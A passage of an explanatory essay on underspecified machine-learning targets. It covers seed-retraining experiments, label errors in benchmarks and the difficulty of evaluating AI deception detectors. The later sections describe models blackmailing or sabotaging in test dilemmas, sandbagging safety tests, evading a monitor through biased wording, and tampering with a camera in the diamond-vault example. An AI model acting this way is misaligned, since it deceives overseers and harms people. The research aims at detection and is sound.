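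*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no test inputs. It uses the network's weights to calculate an approximate distribution of its internal activity, layer by layer. For the same amount of computation, the method was more accurate than sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer. The networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a standard bell curve. Nobody has yet shown the same advantage for a trained safety classifier, whose miss rate is usually far above 10⁻⁸.

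## Experiments in which the same data yield different classifiers

The theorems show that two classifiers can fit the same data and disagree elsewhere, but they do not show how often ordinary training produces such pairs. Researchers have investigated this by training the same system many times on the same data with different random seeds. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training a neural network, such as the starting values of its parameters and the order of the examples. The choice of seed is arbitrary. If a new seed changes the classifier's answer on some input, the data and the training method did not determine that answer.

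### Retraining with a different seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, mostly from Google, reports experiments of this kind in several fields. It defines a pipeline as underspecified if it could return many classifiers with similar error on held-out examples from the training distribution. The usual test measures this error, so it cannot distinguish these classifiers.

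Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the daily rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. Growth of 0.1 per day fits β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 equally well, but infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. The software's forecast depended on the value of D from which it started its search.

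Nobody can write down the competing solutions of a large neural network this way, so D'Amour and colleagues retrained each system with different random seeds and confirmed that the resulting models did about equally well on the held-out test. They then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to check whether a model meets a particular requirement.

The image recognition experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger one. The BiT copies all started from the same network, already trained on another large image collection, and differed only in the random choices made in the last training stage. One set of stress tests used artificially damaged versions of the test photographs, and another (ObjectNet) used new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies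 in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. On ObjectNet, the copies had similar averages, but two copies gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

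### Why the spread matters more than the drop

Accuracy fell on every stress test in the table, but a fall alone is not evidence of underspecification. Suppose engineers train ten copies of the malware scanner that may copy only one of three features, and the software tries the features in a random order each time. With the original four examples, some copies will learn "copy feature 1" and catch every signed program that encrypts files, while the others will learn "copy feature 2" and miss them all. If the engineers add a signed program that encrypts files but mislabel it harmless, all ten will learn "copy feature 2" and miss every such program.

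The uniform failure occurs because the training data favour the wrong rule, so the engineers have to correct the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a real case, a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the ink would help any copy classify those training photographs. Copies vary when the data favour neither rule, and one well-chosen example removes the variation. If only some copies fail a stress test, the others show that the pipeline could have avoided the failure without losing accuracy on ordinary test data.

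The correlation between the copies' scores on the ordinary test and on the damaged photographs was too weak to distinguish from zero, so engineers could not rely on the ordinary test to choose the copies that handled damaged photographs best. D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether the differences between copies could be an accident of which images the test contained, by comparing the spread in scores with what random errors would produce. The spread was much larger than chance would explain on ObjectNet, but not on ordinary photographs.

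Medical classifiers showed the same pattern with smaller samples. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. There were only 287 such images, but chance was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). A similar experiment with skin photographs was less conclusive. Accuracy varied most on two of the skin types. Chance could easily explain the variation for one (p = 0.29), but less easily for the other (p = 0.03).

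In the most informative medical example, a classifier predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients. Doctors diagnose this injury from blood tests. Most patients have the relevant test as part of a routine morning set, but staff may order extra tests at other hours for patients they are worried about. The classifier can therefore use the timing of a test as a sign of risk, although another hospital may schedule its tests differently.

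D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the classifier, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. The versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy. When they shifted the time of day in every record and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly about different patients or different moments. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the classifier did not need that information to do well on it.

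Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, much like features 1 and 2 in the scanner's data, so a formula for predicting a trait can use either one. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 simple formulas for predicting eye pressure that differed in which of these variants they used. The formulas were about equally accurate for British people, but their accuracy varied much more for people from other populations.

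An attacker can also exploit the arbitrary choices. In a network simple enough for D'Amour and colleagues to analyse mathematically, a small shift of the inputs, designed against one trained copy, tripled that copy's error but barely affected a copy with different random parameters. Tests on other copies are therefore poor evidence of how well the copy in use would withstand an attacker who has studied it.

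### A hundred copies of a language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a case in language. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to decide whether one sentence implies another. Fine-tuning means training a model further on labelled examples of one task. The copies differed only in the starting parameters of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

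On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. A diagnostic test used pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A classifier that assumes a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words can do well on ordinary pairs, but it will get this pair wrong. On such swaps of subject and object, the 100 copies scored from 0% to 66%, while guessing would have scored 50%.

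On passive sentences, however, every copy made much the same mistake. None scored above 4% on cases like "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply "The senators helped the managers". These scores alone do not show whether the training data favoured the wrong rule or neither rule.

The good and bad copies seem to differ in more than a few answers. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies that used grammar and those that relied on shared words occupy separate basins of the loss landscape. The loss landscape maps each setting of the network's parameters to its training error, and a basin is a region of low error. McCoy and colleagues suspected something like this and suggested two remedies, a stronger inductive bias or training data that represent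 more kinds of sentence.

Some of the variation between runs can come from using a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real.

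D'Amour and colleagues repeated McCoy's experiment with the larger BERT and also varied the seed used in *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large amount of unlabelled text. They fine-tuned five pretrained models 20 times each. The 100 resulting models again scored within about one point of each other on the standard test, but their scores varied widely on the diagnostic test. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results, so some of the ambiguity arises during pretraining, before the model receives any labelled data.

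These experiments used models that are now old and small. The larger BERT has 340 million parameters, while some language models had 175 billion by 2022. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a newer language model on a narrow task that made it behave badly in general. They then varied the training schedule, looking for a run that fitted the data equally well but behaved better, and found no strong example. The study varied schedules rather than random seeds and covered only one fine-tuning task, but it suggests that what a newer model learns can depend less on chance and more on its pretraining. If so, retraining may produce the same result every time, even when other results would fit the data.

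### Searching for the alternatives

An artificial data set shows that retraining a classifier can fail to reveal ambiguity in the data. Each image is a collage of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four indicate the correct label, so a classifier may use any of them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) report in *Predicting is not Understanding* that classifiers trained in the ordinary way use only a few pixels of the handwritten digit. On test images where only one of the other three pictures indicates the label, these classifiers do no better than guessing. Repeated training produces no variation among them, although at least four rules fit the data.

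Teney and colleagues train several networks together and penalise them for using the same evidence. For each network, they calculate how much its output would change if each pixel were changed slightly on its own. This list of sensitivities is the network's input gradient. The penalty for a pair of networks is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles.

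On its own, this penalty leads to trivial solutions in which each network relies on a different isolated pixel. A second penalty therefore keeps the gradients close to the directions in which realistic images vary. With both penalties and a further round of training, eight networks were enough to find all four rules. The best networks were 99.7% accurate on digits, 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles. Networks trained directly on each of the four tasks scored about the same.

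The method also found alternative classifiers for recognising tumours in images of tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Teney and colleagues retrained only the last step of an existing network and kept the rest fixed. With ordinary training, accuracy at the new hospital was 68.4% and hardly changed between random seeds. With the two penalties and some further training, the best of 12 classifiers reached 82.5%. The fixed part of the network already contained information that could improve accuracy, but ordinary training had not used it.

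To choose the best classifier, Teney and colleagues used labels from the new hospital, which the engineers would not normally have. They estimate that labels for 1% of that hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, would rank the classifiers almost as well as labels for all of them.

### How a few labels can settle the choice

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) needed far fewer labels in some experiments. They imagine training images that show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can fit these images perfectly by recognising either the animal or the background. A single image of a cow in the desert, labelled "cow", rules out the classifier that recognises the background.

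The method first trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. All heads must fit the labelled examples but give different answers on a second, unlabelled set of images from the setting where people will use the classifier. The method then ranks these images by how much the heads disagree about them, and a person labels the images at the top of the list. The head that gets the most of these right becomes the final classifier.

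Training the heads simply to disagree would not work well, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another one disagrees completely while using the same feature. Lee and colleagues instead minimise the *mutual information* between two heads' answers a and b:

Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of answers. Suppose the unlabelled images show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. Two identical heads have a mutual information of ln 2, about 0.69, and so do two opposite heads. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, they agree on half of the images, but neither answer helps to predict the other, so their mutual information is zero.

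Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. In the training data, every waterbird appeared over water and every land bird over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, two ordinary networks trained separately and then combined reached 35% accuracy, while the new method reached 82%. The new method used four labels from the new setting and beat two other methods that used 128. In another experiment, which paired handwritten digits with vehicles, one label was enough to pick the better of two heads.

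So few labels are enough because the first stage leaves only two candidates, and the labels determine which one to use, just as the fifth program determined which of the scanner's two rules to use. Each label therefore matters a great deal. If 5% of labels are wrong and one head is always right, relying on a single label for a disputed image selects the wrong head 5% of the time. Using the majority from five independently labelled images on which the heads disagree reduces this to about 0.1%.

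On a task with photographs of faces, the method's accuracy on the worst group was 55%, while an existing method reached 81% when the researchers could use group labels to tune it. Two heads are too few for the collages, where the data support at least four rules.

Choosing the unlabelled inputs is probably the largest obstacle for a malware scanner. If attackers have not yet used a stolen signing key, last month's uploads contain no signed program that encrypts files, so the heads have no such program to disagree on. Engineers who expect this attack can write such programs and add them to the unlabelled set, even before they know which rules the heads will learn.

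### Whether pretraining supplies the missing assumptions

The strongest reply to the experiments with repeated training and artificial shortcuts is that the labels are ambiguous only for a learner that starts with very little knowledge. People rarely need to see a cow in the desert to understand what "cow" means, because they already know which features usually matter. A network trained on a large part of the world's text and images may have similar knowledge.

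In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained image and text classifiers by requesting labels for the inputs on which the classifiers were least certain. Pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels with this method, but models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. For pretrained models, the method tended to select examples that separate the possible tasks, such as objects on unusual backgrounds.

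Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, compared people and language models on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The label for a sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" might depend on whether it mentions an animal or on whether it mentions an outdoor location. The learner sees labelled sentences one at a time and must work out which feature matters. If the two features vary independently, the chance that both still fit the labels after n examples is 2^(1 − n), or about 6% after five, so a perfect learner would rarely need more than that.

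Over 20 examples, the best model did better than the human participants but much worse than a perfect learner. This model was large and had been trained on human feedback, in which people show or rate good answers. Large models without this training and small models with it both did poorly. People had an advantage on some tasks because of their inductive bias. For example, when the label depended on whether a sentence contained "not", they answered every question correctly after two examples, even though those examples also fitted another rule.

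Tamkin, Handa and colleagues also took a large model that had not been trained on human feedback and fine-tuned it on 272 ambiguous examples from four tasks. On two unseen tasks, it matched the model trained on feedback. Fine-tuning on similar unambiguous examples brought no improvement, so the model seems to have learned to resolve ambiguity through practice. The models date from 2022, and newer ones would presumably do better. But each task had only two possible meanings, both easy to put into words, whereas a safety classifier's data may fit many rules that nobody has thought of.

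Pretraining can also lead a model to the wrong rule. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also behaved in toxic and harmful ways when asked questions unrelated to programming. Models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not show this harmful behaviour.

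The insecure examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "behave harmfully", and they contain no general questions that would distinguish the two. The models moved at least partly towards the broader rule. The educational examples show that an answer's context can change what a model learns from it, even if the answer is just as insecure. A data specification for fine-tuning therefore has to cover an example's apparent purpose as well as its content.

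Zhang and colleagues found that the pretrained model influences this broader behaviour. Before the narrow fine-tuning, they recorded the models' internal activity as the models read the evaluation questions. They could use these recordings to predict, to some extent, how well the fine-tuned model would behave on each question. Pretraining therefore supplies assumptions that the fine-tuning data lack, as the reply claims, but nothing ensures that these are the assumptions the developers want.

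### Training on the test and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of making Anthropic's Claude models behave well. Its main tests place a model in a fictional dilemma where it acts on its own and could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of cases.

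Training the model on about 10,000 conversations that closely resembled the tests, in all of which it had declined to do harm, reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on similar conversations in which the model also discussed its values and reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this text reduced it to about 1%. Training on situations like the test improved the test score but did not reduce bad behaviour on separate automated audits.

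Another training set was much less similar to the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model, which faces no dilemma itself, gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Training on this set improved results on the test dilemmas by the same amount with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the principles better, the rate rose to 19%.

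Other material unlike the tests also helped. In one experiment, documents about the principles combined with stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

One plausible explanation is that 10,000 refusals fit both "do no harm" and "decline when a situation looks like this one". A written reason adds information because the second rule does not account for it. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, but they suspect that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about AI systems that behave badly. If so, developers have to influence what the model falls back on.

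The results also imply that once developers have trained a model on situations like those in a test, they can no longer tell from a good score whether it learned the broad rule or the narrow one. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect but removes little of it. A test unlike anything in the training data can still reveal which rule the model learned.

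### Finding ambiguity and ruling it out

Finding two classifiers that do equally well on held-out data but disagree on an input that matters proves that a task is underspecified, even if such pairs are rare. Failing to find such a pair proves much less. If 100 retrained copies all pass a stress test, the rule of three supports only the claim that fewer than 3% of seeds would produce a copy that fails it. The collages also show that every seed can lead to the same rule even when other rules fit the data equally well.

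A deliberate search for alternative classifiers goes further, but it can find only those that its method can express and that give different outputs on its unlabelled inputs. Teney and colleagues say that diagnosing underspecification "is not a pass-or-fail test", because all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. Kutasov and colleagues similarly warn that a score of 0% on their dilemmas does not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

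Engineers therefore have to decide which ambiguities to look for, and a general measure of robustness is a poor substitute. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 language classifiers, results on different stress tests usually had little correlation unless the tests measured nearly the same thing.

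## What labels can establish when people disagree about the target

A few labels were enough to pick the right classifier in some of those experiments, but only because the labels were correct. Measured error rates are also reliable only if the labels are correct, since a test compares the classifier's answers with the labels and not with the target. Labels are sometimes wrong, and for some targets nobody is sure what a correct label would be.

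### Wrong labels in standard tests

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used trained models to flag doubtful labels, then had five paid workers review each flagged example, or each of a sample for the two largest sets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, as happened with about half of the flagged labels. The share of wrong labels ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches, and averaged at least 3.3%.

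The true share is higher because the workers checked only the labels that the models had flagged. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the workers confirmed errors in about 6% of the labels. Experts then reviewed 1,000 unflagged photographs and rejected the labels of 16%, which brings the estimate for the whole set closer to 20%. Of these 1,000 photographs, only 3% had a clearly better label. Another 9% showed both the labelled object and a second one from the list of categories, so no single label could be fully right.

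Newer tests for language models have similar problems. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, contains 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check each question and its official answer, also using several models' answers as evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer they corrected. Some of this gain may come from clearer wording, and the models' own answers helped the reviewers decide what to change.

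Wrong labels can also hide real failures. Developers often stop using a test once models score around 95%, assuming that the remaining errors are mostly bad labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 such tests and removed or corrected the bad questions. For most of the tests, bad labels and badly written questions explained more than half of the models' apparent failures. But the models also made real mistakes on easy questions. On one kind of question about which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

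### How 3% wrong labels can hide a 3% error rate

Suppose a malware scanner's test set contains 1,000 programs, and 30 of the labels are wrong. A perfect scanner disagrees with those 30 labels, so it scores 97%. A second scanner is wrong about 30 programs. Its score depends on how many of the wrong labels it repeats.

| Wrong labels the second scanner repeats | Correct labels it contradicts | Wrong labels it contradicts | Its score |
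|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 94% |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 97% |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the middle row, the second scanner gets the same score as the perfect one. In the last row, it scores higher. With two possible labels, the measured error rate is e + w − 2b, where e is the true error rate, w is the share of wrong labels, and b is the share of inputs on which the classifier and the label are both wrong. If the scanner's mistakes were independent of the labeling mistakes, b would be 0.09%, and the second scanner would score about 94.2%.

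A classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent of errors in the test labels when the same people, or the same automatic rule, also labelled the training data, because the classifier can learn their habits. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 image classifiers on only the photographs where workers had agreed on a label different from the original. The classifier that best matched the original labels came 29th on the corrected labels, and the one that had come last came first.

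Correcting the labels across all of ImageNet hardly changed the ranking of the classifiers. The models tested on Humanity's Last Exam also kept their ranking after the corrections, although their scores rose by 8 to 12 points. Wrong labels may therefore matter little to someone who only wants the better of two classifiers, unless the two perform similarly. They matter much more to an engineer who must keep the error rate below a fixed limit. If 3% of the "malicious" labels are wrong, even a perfect scanner will appear to miss 3% of malware.

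Engineers can look for wrong labels with little work by rechecking only the inputs on which the classifier and the label disagree. This finds all 30 wrong labels for the perfect scanner but none for the scanner in the last row, which never disagrees with the labels. Engineers therefore also need to recheck a random sample of the inputs on which the two agree. If 300 such checks find no errors, the rule of three supports the claim that fewer than 1% of the agreed answers are wrong.

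Models can do part of this checking. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, and found that 63 of 69 disputed questions had wrong official answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to give the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious questions across seven tests, 95% had wrong official answers, according to a language model that combined other models' opinions. Some of the errors came from older tests whose questions were reused in newer ones.

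Such audits work poorly when the auditing models make the same mistakes as the labellers. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), AI judges missed about a third of the wrong image labels that a human annotator found. In one especially difficult set, they missed almost all of them.

### When reviewers disagree about what is an error

The experts who reviewed ImageNet initially agreed on only 77% of the photographs and settled the rest by discussion. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Humanity's Last Exam* that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a set of health and science questions from the benchmark of the same name, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer counted as disagreement. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the benchmark's biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's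 Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The differences are larger for matters of judgement. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines a data set in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. One AI model reviewed these choices and marked 191 as errors. At least two of three models agreed on 118 of them, and all three on only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. Label quality, meaning how often labels match the target, therefore depends here on which reviewer defines the target.

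A written rule can make labellers more consistent, for instance by stating what counts as an injury in a story. It can also make them consistently wrong, as when engineers use the recorded cost of a patient's hospital care as the label for how ill the patient is. The choice between rules has to be justified by the threat model. For some harms, though, even people who agree on the threat cannot reliably recognise an example of it.

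### The case of deception detectors

A deception detector is a classifier meant to recognise when an AI system is deceiving people, and it may use the system's answers or its internal activity. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a safety test because it expects developers to release it if it seems harmless.

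Without examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception, engineers can count a detector's false alarms but not its misses. Doubtful examples can be worse than none. Suppose a test has 100 transcripts labelled "deceptive", of which 90 are really play-acting and 10 are strategic deception. A detector that recognises only play-acting would catch 90% of the transcripts, while one that recognises only strategic deception would catch 10%. Engineers who relied on this test would choose the first detector, which misses all the strategic deception.

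Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can trust. One reason is that a habit can look like a deliberate strategy. In an earlier experiment, other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which decided on the loans. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. The summaries would look the same whether the model planned to hide its reasons or had only learned a habit of harsher wording for some nationalities. To find out which, researchers would have to change what the model has been told about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

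Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false answer is dishonest, because an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader. A test called MASK casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents after a security incident that nobody else knows about. When the President asked whether everything was secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the answer also described the agent snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze, as a short story would. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher.

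A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini claimed to be Qwen and kept doing so under ordinary questioning. A researcher who knows the model is Gemini might label the claim a lie. Smith and colleagues think the prompt more likely changed the model's belief about its identity, which would make the claim an honest mistake. Telling the model to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

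Judging intent is easier with people and animals because observers usually know something about their goals and can infer their beliefs from how they act. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl of food, it probably hasn't noticed the bowl. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and in a plain conversation the only actions are more statements. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case there may be no fact about current models that would settle the label. The target would then not be precisely specified, and more careful labelling could not help.

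They consider five workarounds. Four of these keep strategic deception as the target and look for better evidence about it:

- **Reading the model's written reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label is fairly clear. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so a detector that merely recognises the incriminating words would look perfect. Future models may be able to deceive without writing down a plan.
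- **Training a known belief into a model.** Researchers can train a model on invented documents until it seems to believe something false, then train it to lie about that. They still have to check that the model holds the belief, which is the original problem again. In one study this training sometimes failed, especially for implausible claims. A model that has learned to hide a belief is even harder to check, unless the belief also affects what it does.
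- **Studying deception in realistic tasks.** A model that writes and runs software takes actions, and these may contradict what it tells its user. Realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations, and Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that the models of 2025 did not deceive strategically in such settings.
- **Training on simple cases and hoping that the detector generalises.** This may well work. But nobody could confirm it without trusted examples of the complex cases, and developers would want confirmation before they delayed a release because of an alarm.

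Smith and colleagues argue that a working detector could already exist without anyone being able to show that it works. This is a serious limitation if the detector is meant to be the main defence, but less serious if an alarm only prompts people to investigate further.

### Labels that repeat the same mistake

In another case, the target is clear but the labels are wrong in a predictable way. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. A sequence that tampers with the camera can look as good as one that stops a thief.

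To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense have inferred that the camera would be tampered with. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using this hidden information. People provide the training labels by answering the question in simple cases where they are confident.

At least two reporters fit these labels. The *direct translator* converts the system's own picture of events into an answer. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would answer after seeing the video and the planned actions.

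| Case | Is the diamond there? | What the video shows | People's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| Obvious theft | no | empty stand | no | no | no |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | no | diamond | yes | no | yes |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of case, the labels cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Adding the third kind favours the human simulator, because people label those cases wrongly and the direct translator's truthful answers are counted as errors. If 200 of 100,000 labels are wrong in this way, the direct translator makes 200 more apparent errors than the human simulator. Ten times as much data from the same labellers would raise the difference to 2,000.

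Adding more labellers does not help either, because a majority vote corrects only independent mistakes. Everyone who watches the same faked video will answer "yes".

Engineers could stage a theft and fake the video, so that they know the correct label is "no". This would rule out a reporter that predicts the answer of someone who saw only the video, but not one that predicts the answer of the better-informed engineers. The second reporter would fail as soon as the system found tampering the engineers could not detect. Extra cameras and sensors make tampering harder but have the same limit.

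The learning method's inductive bias therefore determines which of the two reporters training produces. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the system has already inferred what happened and only has to put it into words. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough for them to reject a method. Such a counterexample doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Under a threat model in which people can follow every plan the system can carry out, the third kind of case never arises and either reporter will do.

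### Choosing a target that people can label

Choosing a narrower target is an obvious reply to both problems. The remaining workaround that Smith and colleagues discuss does this by detecting *known falsehoods*, statements that the model itself believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Researchers can produce these far more easily than strategic deception. With a detector for them, people could also interrogate the model about its earlier behaviour and check whether its answers are known falsehoods.

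An example from Smith and colleagues shows the benefit of this change. Other researchers had asked models a multiple-choice question about how viruses evade the immune system, adding that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon. They could label a wrong answer deceptive if the model normally got the question right. Smith and colleagues found that one model, Gemma 3, often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. This is hardly deception, since the model announced what it was doing. But anyone can check whether a model's answer changes by asking the question with and without the remark about a weapon.

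However, the easily checked label covers only behaviour. To call the wrong answer a known falsehood, researchers still have to establish what the model believed when it gave that answer. All three labelling problems therefore still apply, though less severely. A trained reflex can produce a false sentence, a prompt can change a belief, and it is unclear whether a fictional character's line counts as a falsehood.

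The narrower target also leaves out some of the harm. The loan model could mislead its monitor without saying anything false, by describing some applicants more harshly than others. A detector of known falsehoods might be good enough for a company worried that its chatbot lies to customers about refunds, but it would be a weak defence against a system that conceals its aims by telling selected truths.

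In the diamond example, narrowing the target to questions that people can answer reliably removes the wrong labels, but it also removes the only cases where the two reporters differ, which are the cases people wanted a reporter for.

### Doing without a true target

Yang (2025), in *Undefinable True Target Learning*, proposes the more radical assumption that no true target exists. The idea came from work on microscope images of diseased tissue, where the outline of the region to be marked is inherently ambiguous. Yang treats each expert's outline as an inaccurate target that captures some properties of the disease, whereas the standard approach treats differences between experts as errors around one correct outline.

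In this method, medical experts first label the images. AI experts then look for conflicts between these labels and a list of accepted medical facts, and produce revised labels. The classifier f learns from all the resulting targets t₁ to tᵥ together by minimising a weighted sum of its losses,

α₁ℓ(f(x), t₁) + … + αᵥℓ(f(x), tᵥ)

where x is an image and the weights α add up to 1. With the usual loss for classification, this is equivalent to learning the weighted average of the targets. If two of three equally weighted experts mark a spot as tumour, the best output for that spot is 2/3. Such a classifier preserves the disagreement that a majority vote would discard, and engineers could have it abstain when the output is close to 1/2.

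Yang gives up the ordinary meaning of an error rate. Without a true target, a test can measure only how well the classifier's answers agree with what the experts know. This is reasonable for the blurred edge of a tumour, where there may be no exact line. But the theorems about the labels assume that the experts' knowledge is correct and describes properties of the true target, so they require at least part of the target to exist. Yang replies that if such assumptions fail, the conclusions become weaker but not invalid. Yang also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how widely the method applies.

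When the experts share a mistake, the method reproduces it. Everyone who watches the faked video labels the diamond as present, so every target contains the same error, as does any average of them. A classifier that learns this average is designed to be a human simulator, which predicts the labels people would give.

When experts disagree, someone still has to decide how to combine their labels, and the threat model can guide that decision. Yang notes that the union of several outlines gives a more complete target, while their intersection gives a more accurate one. Engineers should probably train on every spot that any expert marked if the main danger is an overlooked tumour, and only on the spots that all of them marked if the main danger is unnecessary surgery.

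## Projects that tried to train a classifier that rarely misses

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to build a filter that would, as far as anyone could tell, never miss. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and a classifier has to reject any fourth sentence in which someone gets hurt. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that they chose injuries arbitrarily. Hardly anyone needs to keep injuries out of stories, but most people recognise one when they read it. The simple task let a large team of non-experts label the data and let the researchers aim for error rates that machine learning projects rarely try to measure.

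### An injury filter for stories

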